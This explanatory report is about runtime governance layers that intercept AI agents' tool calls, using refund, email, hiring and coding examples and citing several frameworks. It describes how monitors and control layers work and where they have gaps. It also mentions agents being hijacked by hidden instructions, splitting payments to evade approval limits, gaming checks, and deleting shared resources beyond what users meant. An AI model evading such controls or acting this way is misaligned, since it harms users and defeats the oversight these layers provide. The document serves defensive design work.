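# When an AI deployment needs a runtime governance layer, and when one fits poorly

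## What a runtime governance layer does and what it costs

A runtime governance layer is software that examines an AI system's actions while the system runs, before they take effect. It can allow, refuse, alter or pause an action, or hand the decision to a person. Demand for this software comes mostly from the use of AI agents, which are language models that can call functions in other programs, known as tools, to look up a record, send an email or move money. Filters on a chatbot's wording help little here. *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer*, a paper from the consultancy Deloitte, points out that such filters screen prompts and answers but not the agent's actions in other systems.

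A runtime layer also differs from monitoring. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), the layer sits between the model and the application and can change a run, while monitoring tools collect traces of the run for engineers to read later. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says most companies can log what their AI systems did but cannot interrupt what the systems are about to do.

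The ability to interrupt an AI system has drawbacks that vary a great deal between deployments. Some can wait an hour for an answer, while others allow only a few milliseconds or run where nobody is watching.

### One refund, from proposal to effect

An online shop might use an agent to handle customer service. When a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken, the agent looks up the order and decides to refund 400 dollars. No money has moved yet. The decision exists only as a tool call, a short structured message containing the name of the refund function, the order number, the amount and the payment method.

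Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven points at which a layer can intercept an agent, and the refund passes through all of them. The agent forms a plan, retrieves the order, selects the refund tool, fills in the arguments and commits the call. The payment system's reply then comes back to the agent, and the layer seals a record of the whole action. The commit matters most because until then the layer can stop the refund by dropping a message; afterwards the shop has to get its money back from the customer. Tallam notes that most existing systems intercept at the commit because the tool's interface is there, although by then the layer has less information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

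How much a check can catch depends on the information it receives. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services, gives an example rule that permits a refund if the request comes from one named user and the amount is under 500 dollars. A 400-dollar refund for a coffee machine would meet the amount test even if the customer had never bought the machine, because the rule has no access to the order.

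*LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that must follow company policy, describes a subtler case. A customer wants a refund to a Mastercard. The card is on the customer's profile, so it passes a general check for a valid payment method. Another rule then checks the order's payment history and blocks the refund call, because the customer paid with a gift card and refunds must go back to the original payment method. The agent explains this, the customer accepts, and the corrected call goes through.

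Some violations appear only across several actions. Tallam observes that if refunds above a threshold need approval, an agent could pay out the same sum through a series of small credits. Tallam's remedy is to attach the approval requirement to the ability to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. Taken literally, that would require a person to approve every five-dollar credit. A running total for each customer would keep the threshold and catch a series of small credits, but the layer would then have to keep a record of what it had already allowed.

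### What the layer can answer, and what it records

The simplest responses are to allow the call or refuse it. A refusal need not end the agent's work. *LedgerAgent* has one verdict that drops the call and returns the reason, and another that ends the episode. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents offers a similar choice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also lets a check change the call's input or add information to the conversation, so a layer could correct the payment method instead of refusing the call.

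Tallam adds finer-grained responses. The layer can hold the refund until a second check finishes or the warehouse confirms that the machine has come back. It can allow this refund but withdraw the agent's permission to issue another in the same session. It can escalate the decision to a person. It can also roll back a completed action. Rollback is the hardest response to build because each action needs a matching reverse action, and some have none. Tallam treats an executed bank transfer as irreversible and would require approval beforehand.

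None of this helps if the agent has another route to the payment system. ISACA's article distinguishes the point where software makes a decision from the point where it enforces it, and reports that many companies have only the first, so they can score an action's risk but the action goes ahead regardless. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway, outside the agent's own code, that intercepts every call sent through it. Deloitte proposes a short-lived signed token for each approved action and its parameters, so that an approval to pay 400 dollars cannot be used to pay 4,000.

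Runtime checks can still easily leave gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. If an agent in the middle issues a refund, neither check covers that action. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

The layer also keeps a record of its decisions. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a design in which each entry holds the proposed action, its target and parameters, the decision, the rules applied and a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the entry to the one before it, so that later tampering can be detected. McCann, who works for the software vendor Mashin, built a refund agent on this design and ran 200 simulated requests through it. The agent proposed 847 actions, of which the layer allowed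 423, denied 312 and escalated 112.

McCann then replayed the recorded actions with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000 and found that 89 of the 312 denied actions would have gone through. An operator would want to know that before changing the limit. The replay cannot show what the agent or the customer would have done next if those actions had been allowed, and because McCann simulated the requests, the proportions can't be used to predict those in a real shop.

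### Four kinds of checker

A fixed rule checks written conditions without using a model, and it gives the same answer to the same input. It is very fast. McCann measured about a millionth of a second for a set of 20 rules. But if the rule is worded wrongly, its decisions will be wrong too. AWS's stated requirement is for refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

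A classifier is a model that sorts an action into allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one that checks each of a programming agent's tool calls for destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files, before the call runs. A shop could train one on past refund fraud. A small classifier takes roughly tens of milliseconds to check an action, and one built on a large language model can take a second or so.

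A model judge is a language model that reasons in text about whether an action should proceed. It can read the conversation and the returns policy together and consider whether damage reported after eight months still counts as a broken delivery. A limit on the refund amount can't settle that question. Each check takes the same order of time as one of the agent's own steps, which Tallam puts at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds, mostly spent running models and waiting for tools.

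A person can do what the model judge does, and can also phone the customer or decide that the policy is wrong. Human review takes minutes at best, and hours if the request joins a queue. With OpenAI's toolkit, the run stops during the wait and the application stores its state. The same run resumes once somebody approves or rejects the tool call.

A person takes about a hundred million times as long as a rule to make a decision, which is a good reason to combine the methods. A shop might use a rule to approve refunds under 50 dollars, a classifier to decide those up to 500, and people to decide the rest. The classifier would then decide the coffee machine refund.

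### Before the action or beside it

A synchronous check must finish before the action takes effect, so the shop keeps the 400 dollars until the check finishes. An asynchronous check runs beside the action or after it, so it can only limit or repair harm. The customer gets the money at once, and if a fraud classifier flags the claim ten minutes later, the shop can freeze the account, ask for the money back and stop the next refund.

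OpenAI offers both blocking and parallel checks on incoming requests. It recommends blocking checks where starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more than some wasted work. With parallel checks, the agent may have acted before the check finishes. Tallam bases the choice on the action. A sensitive action waits for every check, while a low-stakes one may go ahead if the system can reverse it later. Reversibility therefore matters as much as speed, since the shop can reverse an account credit but cannot unsend an email.

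### The costs

The most obvious drawback is delay, which is small for fixed rules. McCann's whole procedure took about half a millisecond per action, nearly all of it spent writing the record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested runtime rules on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, where mean running time changed by under 7 percent and mean API cost (the charge for model calls) by under 4 percent. These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of model judges, because a judge adds another model call to every action it reviews, which increases both delay and computing costs.

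Wrongful blocks do more harm than they appear to. A customer with a good claim waits or gives up, and the agent takes extra steps looking for a way around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that after a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, and that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Enough mistaken blocks therefore return the work to a person.

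Reviewers' time is probably the easiest requirement to underestimate. McCann's 112 escalations came from 200 customer requests. At five minutes each, they would take a reviewer over nine hours. Tallam concedes that too much escalation spoils the service the agent was meant to improve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who face constant approval prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

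A runtime governance layer also needs upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from everything else, safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Refund rules likewise need updating whenever the shop adds a payment method or rewrites its returns policy. ISACA's article finds that most companies have not settled who is responsible for this work, which is split among security staff, platform engineers and the teams that build the applications.

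The last cost is a new point of failure. A layer that every refund must pass through can stop every refund.

### When the layer itself fails

If a check crashes or times out, the system needs a fallback. A layer fails open if it lets actions proceed without the check, and fails closed if it stops them. If the shop's layer fails open, refunds go out unchecked until the outage ends, which gives fraudsters a reason to cause outages. If it fails closed, honest customers wait for their refunds until the check works again.

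Governance layers differ in what they do by default when a check cannot run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library explains that the run continues unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. The library calls this default "Fail-Safe", though it fails open. For agents doing cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI advises failing closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Tallam also makes failing closed the default. AWS's rules deny any action that no rule permits, but this default does not cover an outage of the rule engine, which needs a separate decision.

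Failing closed suits refunds because a late refund does little damage. It suits a system badly if stopping is itself dangerous.

### Two limits

A runtime governance layer can fail under a time limit, when its check cannot finish before the action is due, or under an autonomy limit, when nobody is there to receive an escalation.

A system can have too little time for automatic checks, no person available to handle escalations, or both. If the shop's agent answers the telephone, a model judge that needs four seconds is too slow for the pause between two sentences, but a supervisor in the same room can take over the call. If the agent prepares refunds overnight for the bank to collect at six, automatic checks have hours to run, but the staff don't arrive until nine, so no one can review an escalated refund in time. The 400-dollar refund in a staffed office during the day is an easy case because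 it has neither limit. An uncrewed vehicle that is out of radio contact and has an obstacle ahead has both.

Time limits and autonomy limits also rule out different checkers. As the time available shrinks, the person becomes too slow to use, then the model judge, then the classifier, though a fixed rule may still fit. An autonomy limit rules out only the person, but the three automatic checkers can then no longer refer cases they cannot decide to a person.

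People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to build. Some would check every action, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which one will do the damage. Others would reserve the delay and expense of checks for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. A third group would limit the agent's powers in advance, for example by capping its payments at a small sum instead of having a layer judge each one. A fourth wants a person with the authority to refuse actions to decide the consequential cases, however good the software becomes.

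## The case for checking every action before it takes effect

The idea of checking everything predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described how shared computers could protect stored information from unauthorized use or change. One of its design principles is complete mediation, which Tallam restates as a check on every access to every object. Tallam extends the principle from single accesses to sequences of actions, and from stored files to the steps an agent takes while it works.

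In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) give three reasons why older controls fit agents badly. An agent may exist for a single task, so requiring a person to register the agent first either delays the work or leads people to bypass the control. An agent also chooses its actions as it runs, so nobody can list them all when writing the rules. Finally, anyone who can call an API can create an agent, so a company has no complete list of its agents. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that better-behaved models would not change this, because an agent's authority depends on how a company deploys it, not on the model.

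They divide the work of governing agents into five functions, which they call primitives. Discovery finds the agents and the actions they attempt. Identity proves which agent is calling. Governance must decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, because a later decision is "not a control but a report". Attestation keeps a signed record that an outsider can verify without the vendor's help. Supply chain tracks the agent's components, including its model and the tool descriptions it reads, because an agent with a compromised component could pass the other four checks.

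Their design refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so an operator can decide whether to define it. It keeps one row per type of action rather than per attempt, because a refused agent tends to retry and could fill the table.

Both authors work for Aurite AI, which makes the product they describe. Tallam lists an address at the company Kamiwaza and discloses taking part in a Cloud Security Alliance working group on managing autonomous actions at runtime. Neither paper reports how a layer performed across many real deployments.

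### Harmless steps that add up to harm

The main argument for checking every action is that steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as with the series of small credits. Tallam gives the example of a programming agent that reads passwords to configure software and also opens pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on projects outside the company. Both are ordinary tasks that a rule applied to each call separately would allow, but one after the other they can publish a password.

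Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly report and draft a message about it. The agent is allowed to read finance files, write drafts and send messages outside the company. It then addresses the message to someone outside the company, either by mistake or because it followed an instruction hidden in a document.

| Step | Authority needed | Rule that sees one call | Rule with session state |
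|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Read finance files | Allow | Allow, and withdraw external sending |
| Save a summary as a draft | Write drafts | Allow | Allow |
| Send the summary to the outside address | Send externally | Allow | Refuse |

Session state is the layer's record of what the agent has done since the session began. In Tallam's design, reading the report triggers a step called narrowing, which removes one permission from the agent for the rest of the session. If K is the set of things the agent may do, the layer replaces K with K minus "send externally". When the agent later selects the mail tool, it is no longer allowed to send to an outside address.

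The agent might try to pass the message to a second agent whose own account can send mail anywhere. Tallam's layer therefore calculates authority across the whole chain of delegation, from the user through each agent:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

An action is possible only if every member of the chain has the power to take it. The first agent has lost the power to send externally, so the second can't use its own power on the first agent's behalf. Each grant of authority also expires, and a delegated grant can't outlast the one it came from.

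This approach is attractive because the layer does not need to detect whether someone has tricked the agent. Tallam aims to block the effect a hidden instruction is meant to produce, however persuasive its wording.

The example also shows why the position covers *every* action. Reading the report did no damage, but a layer that ignored low-risk reads would have had no reason to refuse the message. Tallam argues that the layer should watch even steps it never blocks, because later decisions depend on a record of them. This is a good argument for recording every action but a weaker one for judging every action, since a selective layer could record that the agent had read the report and run a full check only on the message.

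Session state also leaves a gap because it ends with the session. If the agent saves a draft of its summary on Monday and sends it in a new session on Tuesday, a rule that covers only the current session would let it through. To catch this, the company would have to label the draft as confidential when the agent writes it.

### What Tallam tested

Tallam built the part of the layer that makes decisions and simulated the rest, including the agent and the systems that would carry out the decisions. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, the software always calculated authority correctly according to the formula. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a power the delegator did not hold. Each decision took microseconds.

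Tallam then replayed a few attacks. When an external send followed a confidential read, the software narrowed the agent's authority. It denied a write by a second agent that lacked the authority to make it, and rejected a forged delegation.

Tallam also tested whether the layer could detect tampering with its records, which use linked fingerprints like McCann's. Each of 2,000 trials deleted one record at random, and the linked fingerprints alone revealed 88.2 percent of the deletions. They missed deletions of the last record in the log, because no later record refers to it. When the software also certified the latest record at intervals, it detected every deletion.

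These results show that the software follows its specification. They are weak evidence that it would protect a company, because no language model chose any of the actions and the replayed attacks came from Tallam's own case studies. A real agent might cause the same harm by a route the rules do not cover, or fail at ordinary work because the layer has removed a capability it needs. Tallam acknowledges this and leaves the full test to later work. The suggested starting point is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in settings such as email, banking and travel booking.

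Tallam also claims that no regulated company will deploy an agent without such a layer. On this view, the layer increases the useful work agents do, even if it blocks some of that work, because these companies would otherwise use no agents. Tallam's examples are banks, where a second person must approve certain payments, and hospitals, where an agent should see only the records it needs for its task.

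The claim is plausible for those examples, but Tallam gives no data on what regulated companies deploy. ISACA observes that most companies can log their AI systems' actions but not interrupt them, which suggests that many deploy without a layer, though ISACA does not single out regulated firms. Tallam does offer evidence on how protection affects the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, a defence that restricts where an agent can send data, completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. That loss is modest, but CaMeL is a different system. The banking and hospital examples also concern particular payments and records, so they do not show that everything else an agent does needs checking.

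### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that observes every step and makes no mistakes cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that halt a program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The paper proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

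A safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run. More exactly, let Γ be the set of runs that obey the rule. If a run σ breaks the rule, there must be some step i at which the violation has become permanent, whatever steps τ come next:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. If a rule has no such point, there is never a moment when the monitor should halt the program.

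Schneider's example of an enforceable rule, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is almost the same as Tallam's case. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. Basin and co-authors (2012) also classify access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable. Schneider's monitors already remember past actions, so adding session state does not get around his limit.

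A layer cannot enforce rules that require something to happen. It can stop a shop's agent from paying a refund it should not pay, but it cannot make the agent pay one that the shop owes. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. Because the seller could still deliver later, there is never a definite point at which the rule has been violated.

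A deadline would create such a point, but the monitor still might not be able to enforce the rule, because the deadline passes even if the monitor halts the program. Schneider's result therefore holds in only one direction. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and there are some it can't enforce.

Information leaks are a less obvious difficulty, because the monitor sees only one run. Whether a message reveals something about the quarterly report depends on whether the message would have been different if the report had been different, and checking that takes at least two runs. The ban on external messages after a confidential read is a stricter substitute that prevents the leak but also stops the agent from booking a restaurant table by email. Schneider points out that such stricter rules can forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, every run.

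Tallam's layer can change an action or examine the agent's plan, as well as halt the agent. Schneider considered monitors that substitute an acceptable step for a forbidden one and found no material difference. Monitors that can both insert and suppress steps can enforce some additional rules, but they still evaluate one run at a time. A plan gives the layer some information about the future, but the agent can depart from it, so the layer still has to check the steps themselves.

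### Harms that appear only across many cases

Hiring bias is an example of a harm that can't be seen in any single run. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 job applicants, half of them women, and invites 150 men and 100 women to interview. Each rejection may have a defensible reason, such as a missing qualification. A monitor that checked the applications one at a time would find no reason to halt the agent, because the disparity appears only across the whole set.

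Supporters of checking every action can reply that the layer keeps records. It could treat the whole recruitment round as one run and count the invitations for each group. A rule might then halt the agent if women's invitation rate fell below four-fifths of men's at any point after the first 200 decisions. Such a rule is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite decision.

Tallam describes a similar check for an agent that a user has told to clean up next week's calendar. The agent is authorized to cancel any one meeting, but cancelling most of them could ruin the user's week. A limit on how many meetings it may cancel without approval would catch this.

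This kind of memory lets the layer address any harm that can be expressed as a running total with a threshold. It works better for calendars than for hiring. A calendar agent can be stopped at its fifth cancellation before it does much harm, but the hiring rule takes effect only after the agent has rejected many applicants. Blocking the next rejection would not help those already rejected, and the next applicant may be unqualified. The employer would also have to tell the layer each applicant's sex, which it may have deliberately kept out of screening.

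The total may not show bias, since the two groups of applicants could differ in their qualifications. A more exact test is whether the agent would have invited the same woman if she had been a man. This is the information problem again, with information passing from the applicant's sex to the decision. The answer depends on a run that never happened, so no log contains it. An auditor could create that run by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, but this would test the agent, not check a live action.

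Logs are still useful for finding harm afterwards. An auditor with only some of Tallam's records can set an outer limit on what the agent did, and this worked in all 1,000 simulated workflows. An employer with good records could discover the disparity, stop using the agent and reconsider the rejected applicants, so the layer would help repair harm it had failed to prevent.

### Actions that never reach the layer

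Even an enforceable rule needs a place where the layer can apply it. Schneider's monitors work only if they receive every relevant step, they can stop the program, and the program can't interfere with them. The first condition is hard to meet because a rule against sending messages, for example, has to cover every way of sending one, and Schneider warned that some may lie deep inside the system. Tallam gives a modern example, a calendar invitation that carries meeting details to an outside guest. As with refunds, Tallam would attach the rule to the power to transmit information rather than to the tool, but that covers invitations only if somebody has noticed that they transmit information.

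Where a layer can intercept an action also depends on the software that runs the agent. Tallam reports that the commit is always available, that few systems expose the agent's plan, and that access to the points in between is inconsistent. By Tallam's own account, a layer that can intervene only at the commit provides a fraction of the design's protection.

A company that rents an agent from a vendor may be unable to check each action before it takes effect. If a recruitment agent reads and ranks applications entirely on the vendor's servers, the employer receives the list only after all the steps that produced it have happened. The employer can check the list before using it. The employer can also place a governance layer in front of its own systems if the vendor's agent has to call them. But it cannot check the agent's internal steps unless the vendor provides a way to do so.

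Some agents may never call the layer. Oswal and Cadeddu consider these the most important ones to find, but the discovery part of their product is unfinished. They have built a library that scans code for unknown agents, but the running system doesn't use it. They describe four of the five primitives as built and running in their abstract, but mark both discovery and supply chain as partial in their more detailed status table.

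The paper also reports that a component meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The system had treated the absence of errors as proof that the component was working. To find out whether a layer checks every action, an operator would therefore do better to send it some actions it should refuse.

Oswal and Cadeddu do not recommend their design for every deployment. If an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did, they consider checks inside the agent's own program simpler, faster and sufficient.

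## The case for checking only where the stakes justify it

Oswal and Cadeddu make an exception for small, predictable agents. Supporters of selective checking apply the same reasoning to individual actions. They argue that most of what an agent does is harmless or easy to undo, so a company should keep its slow and expensive checks for actions where a mistake would be severe, hard to reverse or far-reaching.

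Dayos, a company that sells automation software, rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated about 60 percent of requests as low in severity and fully reversible, and 10 percent as severe and hard to reverse. The figures come from a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They are one company's ratings of its own work, and the proportions would be very different for an agent that trades shares.

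### What raises the stakes

Severity is how much damage a wrong action does. IMDA contrasts an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can restore the earlier state. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but IMDA adds that even a simple change becomes hard to undo once it creates an obligation, such as a contract.

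Reach is how many people, systems or assets one wrong action can affect. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, give the example of fraud detection. A faulty model at one bank declines that bank's customers, while one that several banks rent can decline customers at all of them at once.

These criteria measure how bad a mistake would be, and a mistake can be minor by one criterion but serious by another. A wrongly declined card payment may involve a small sum but cause the customer to miss a train, which nobody can undo.

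Exposure to untrusted content makes mistakes more likely. An agent that reads only documents its company maintains is less likely to encounter a hidden instruction than one that browses the web. Another company in IMDA's framework, Stability Solutions, gives its 26 internal agents wide access to company information. But its first agent for outsiders uses a restricted set of data, and employees vet each message before the agent receives it.

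Mistakes are also more likely when a task is novel, meaning it falls outside the cases the rules cover or the agent has handled before. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median.

Legal duty can justify a check even when the likely harm is small. In the United States, Regulation E sets deadlines for a bank to investigate a customer's claim that an electronic transfer was unauthorised or wrong. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary finding and 45 days to reach a final one. If an agent closed a 30-dollar dispute without investigating it, the bank could be in breach, but a rule that selects actions for checking by dollar amount would miss it.

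### Auto mode's three tiers

A programmer might ask Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent searches the project for the faulty function, edits the file and runs the tests. In auto mode, each step falls into a different tier.

The search belongs to the first tier, where actions run without a classifier call. Anthropic keeps a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can add their own rules, such as one that always allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that permits every shell command. Many users write such rules for convenience while approving other actions by hand, but in auto mode the rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

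The second tier is edits to files inside the project. These also skip the classifier, because the programmer can review them afterwards through version control, which stores successive versions of the files. Skipping the classifier also avoids delaying routine coding.

That reasoning holds for files already stored in version control. It is weaker for work that hasn't been saved there yet, which an agent could overwrite for good. An edit may also take effect before anyone reviews it, for instance if a test server reloads the file automatically. Tencent chose a different rule for its own programming agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, it reads files freely but by default asks before editing them, and each permission lasts only for the session. Users can relax this for low-risk projects such as internal documentation.

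Everything else goes to the third tier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the launch of further agents. Running the tests takes a shell command, so the classifier checks it unless the user has a narrow rule that allows it.

### A quick check, then a reasoned one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system) is instructed to give a one-word verdict without reasoning and to block if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict determines whether the command runs.

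The third tier thus has its own stages, and it reserves computationally intensive reasoning for actions that look suspicious. The first stage can be overcautious because the second corrects most of its false alarms. In Anthropic's test on real traffic, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. It also takes less computation than a separate check would, since the system can reuse most of its processing of the text both stages read.

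Both stages apply the same policy, which closely matches the criteria for stakes. Its more than twenty default rules cover irreversible deletion, data leaks, weakened security, untrusted code and interference with shared systems. The classifier compares the action with these rules, looks for an exception, then considers what the user authorised. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

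The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not argue its way past the check, and the results because hidden instructions enter through them.

Reading a file changes nothing, but the file may contain an instruction meant to hijack the agent. A separate probe therefore scans tool results, including the contents of files read in the first tier, and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like a hijacking attempt.

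Selective checking still requires intercepting every action, because software has to examine each tool call to assign it a tier. That sorting is itself a fixed rule applied to every call. The company saves model calls and human attention. The disagreement with those who would check every action is therefore mostly about which actions should get more than a fixed rule.

### Autonomy by task, procedure and hospital unit

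Auto mode sorts actions by tool and location. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for hospitals in which an agent's freedom also depends on its record. The agent coordinates care, for example by finding a place in a nursing facility for a patient ready to leave hospital.

ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent drafts actions but does not carry them out. At Level 1 a person must approve each action. At Level 2 the agent may act alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks.

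The level applies to one type of task, under one version of a pathway, in one hospital unit. A pathway is a care procedure written as rules that software can apply. An agent might send routine reminders by itself on one ward but need approval for them on another, where it has no track record. The version matters because good results under an old procedure are weak evidence about a new one. ClinGuard sets a new baseline for normal behaviour whenever the hospital changes the pathway, the policies or the model.

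A circuit breaker can also lower the agent's level of autonomy automatically and send the remaining tasks to people if near misses or delays increase, or if some groups of patients fare worse than others. An approval rate of 100 percent raises an alarm if the policies have not changed recently, since the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

Unlike auto mode, ClinGuard runs every action that changes something through the same sequence of rule-based checks, and the stakes determine how strict they are. The software might require 90 percent confidence in its reading of a clinical note by default, more for a change of medication and less for an administrative draft. Checking every such action is practical for hospitals because the checks took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted around 25 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the agent's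 model.

The evidence for the design is still limited. Wu and colleagues tested a prototype on past and synthetic patient records, not in live care. No transaction in their performance tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests did not measure how well an agent would use its autonomy. A planned trial at Duke University's hospitals would cover Levels 0 and 1 only.

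### Scoring autonomy and reach separately

Aldridge and Krawciw rate whole systems instead of single actions. Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for autonomy (A), reversibility (R), blast radius (B), which is their term for reach, and how often its decision policy changes (M). The overall score is a weighted average:

Score = w_A·A + w_R·R + w_B·B + w_M·M

Each institution chooses its own weights, which add up to one. A score of 2.5 or more would require real-time controls, such as an automatic kill switch.

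They separate autonomy from blast radius because a system can be low on one and high on the other. Their example is a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, where people made every trading decision. They cite press reports that its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026, after it borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. They give the fund 1 for autonomy and 3 for blast radius, and conclude that a score based only on autonomy and policy change would have made it look safe.

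The full formula has the same weakness. With equal weights, their ratings give the fund a score between 1.75 and 2.0, well below the threshold, because its low autonomy offsets its enormous reach.

The reversibility scale also lowers the risk score when harm can't be undone. An agent that declines suspicious payments gets 1 because nobody can undo the harm to a wrongly refused customer. With equal weights, the agent scores between 2.0 and 2.5, so it might escape mandatory controls. If 3 meant irreversible, it would score between 2.5 and 3.0 and always require them. The paper is inconsistent about the scale, since it rates the hedge fund's reversibility 2 to 3 but also calls it impaired.

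A company could keep the separate ratings for severity, reversibility and reach without averaging them. Any action or system with the worst rating on at least one of the three would then get a full check. This would produce more checks, but a good rating on one criterion could no longer offset the worst rating on another.

### Official guidance on approval points

The European Union's AI Act sorts whole AI systems by their area of use and potential for harm, while Singapore's framework advises companies on which of an agent's individual actions need a person's approval. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, announced the first version in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which presented it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

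IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could create liability. Irreversible actions, including permanent deletion, payments and messages, also call for approval, as does unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

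These approval points match most of the criteria for stakes, but IMDA leaves the thresholds to each company. Taken literally, the advice on irreversible actions would cover every email an agent sends. A company would still have to decide whether a delivery notification needs the same approval as a legal notice.

In its framework, IMDA also suggests refusing an agent's action by default if no approval policy covers it or the approver is unreachable. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may not follow.

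Dayos, for example, turns such criteria into tiers. Its agent handles low-risk requests, such as password resets, once the requester confirms the proposed solution. For harder problems, such as a failed connection between two systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle security changes or software releases. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, grades its agents by five levels of agency and is adding a runtime enforcement layer before it enables the higher levels.

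### When the tier is wrong

The main objection to selective checking is that someone has to estimate the stakes before the full check, and an action whose stakes they underestimate may never get one. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. That tier is right for ordinary requests but badly wrong when an impostor asks for the reset, because the impostor also confirms it and may have copied the victim's files by the time anyone reverses it.

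Agents make this kind of error too. One threat Anthropic lists is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. In a related incident from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else.

Supporters of selective checking can reply that the agent should not choose the tier. In auto mode the tier depends on the tool and the file's location, so an agent that wrongly believes a database is disposable still has to send its delete command to the classifier. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so it would block the deletion of the job.

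This protects against the agent's mistaken beliefs only if the layer's facts are informative. The same command can reach a test database or the live one, depending on an address in a settings file. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so if a query had shown that another team owned the database, the check wouldn't include that fact. A company can give the layer a list of its shared systems, but somebody then has to keep it current.

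A more cautious reply is to send unfamiliar actions to a higher tier. *VeriWeave Govern*, by Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), describes a layer that refuses an action if any rule forbids it. The layer sends an action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence such as a change approval is missing, or if no rule covers the action. Some high-impact actions go to a person even when the evidence is complete. The layer allows only the remaining actions.

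In 60,000 synthetic test cases, this layer never allowed an action it should have stopped. Its drawback appeared in a smaller test of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, where two people independently judged each case. The rule-based systems were more conservative, and a language model came closer to the human judgments. Sending unfamiliar actions to review also doesn't catch a familiar action with the wrong target. For example, "Delete the test database" may match a rule even when the database is the live one.

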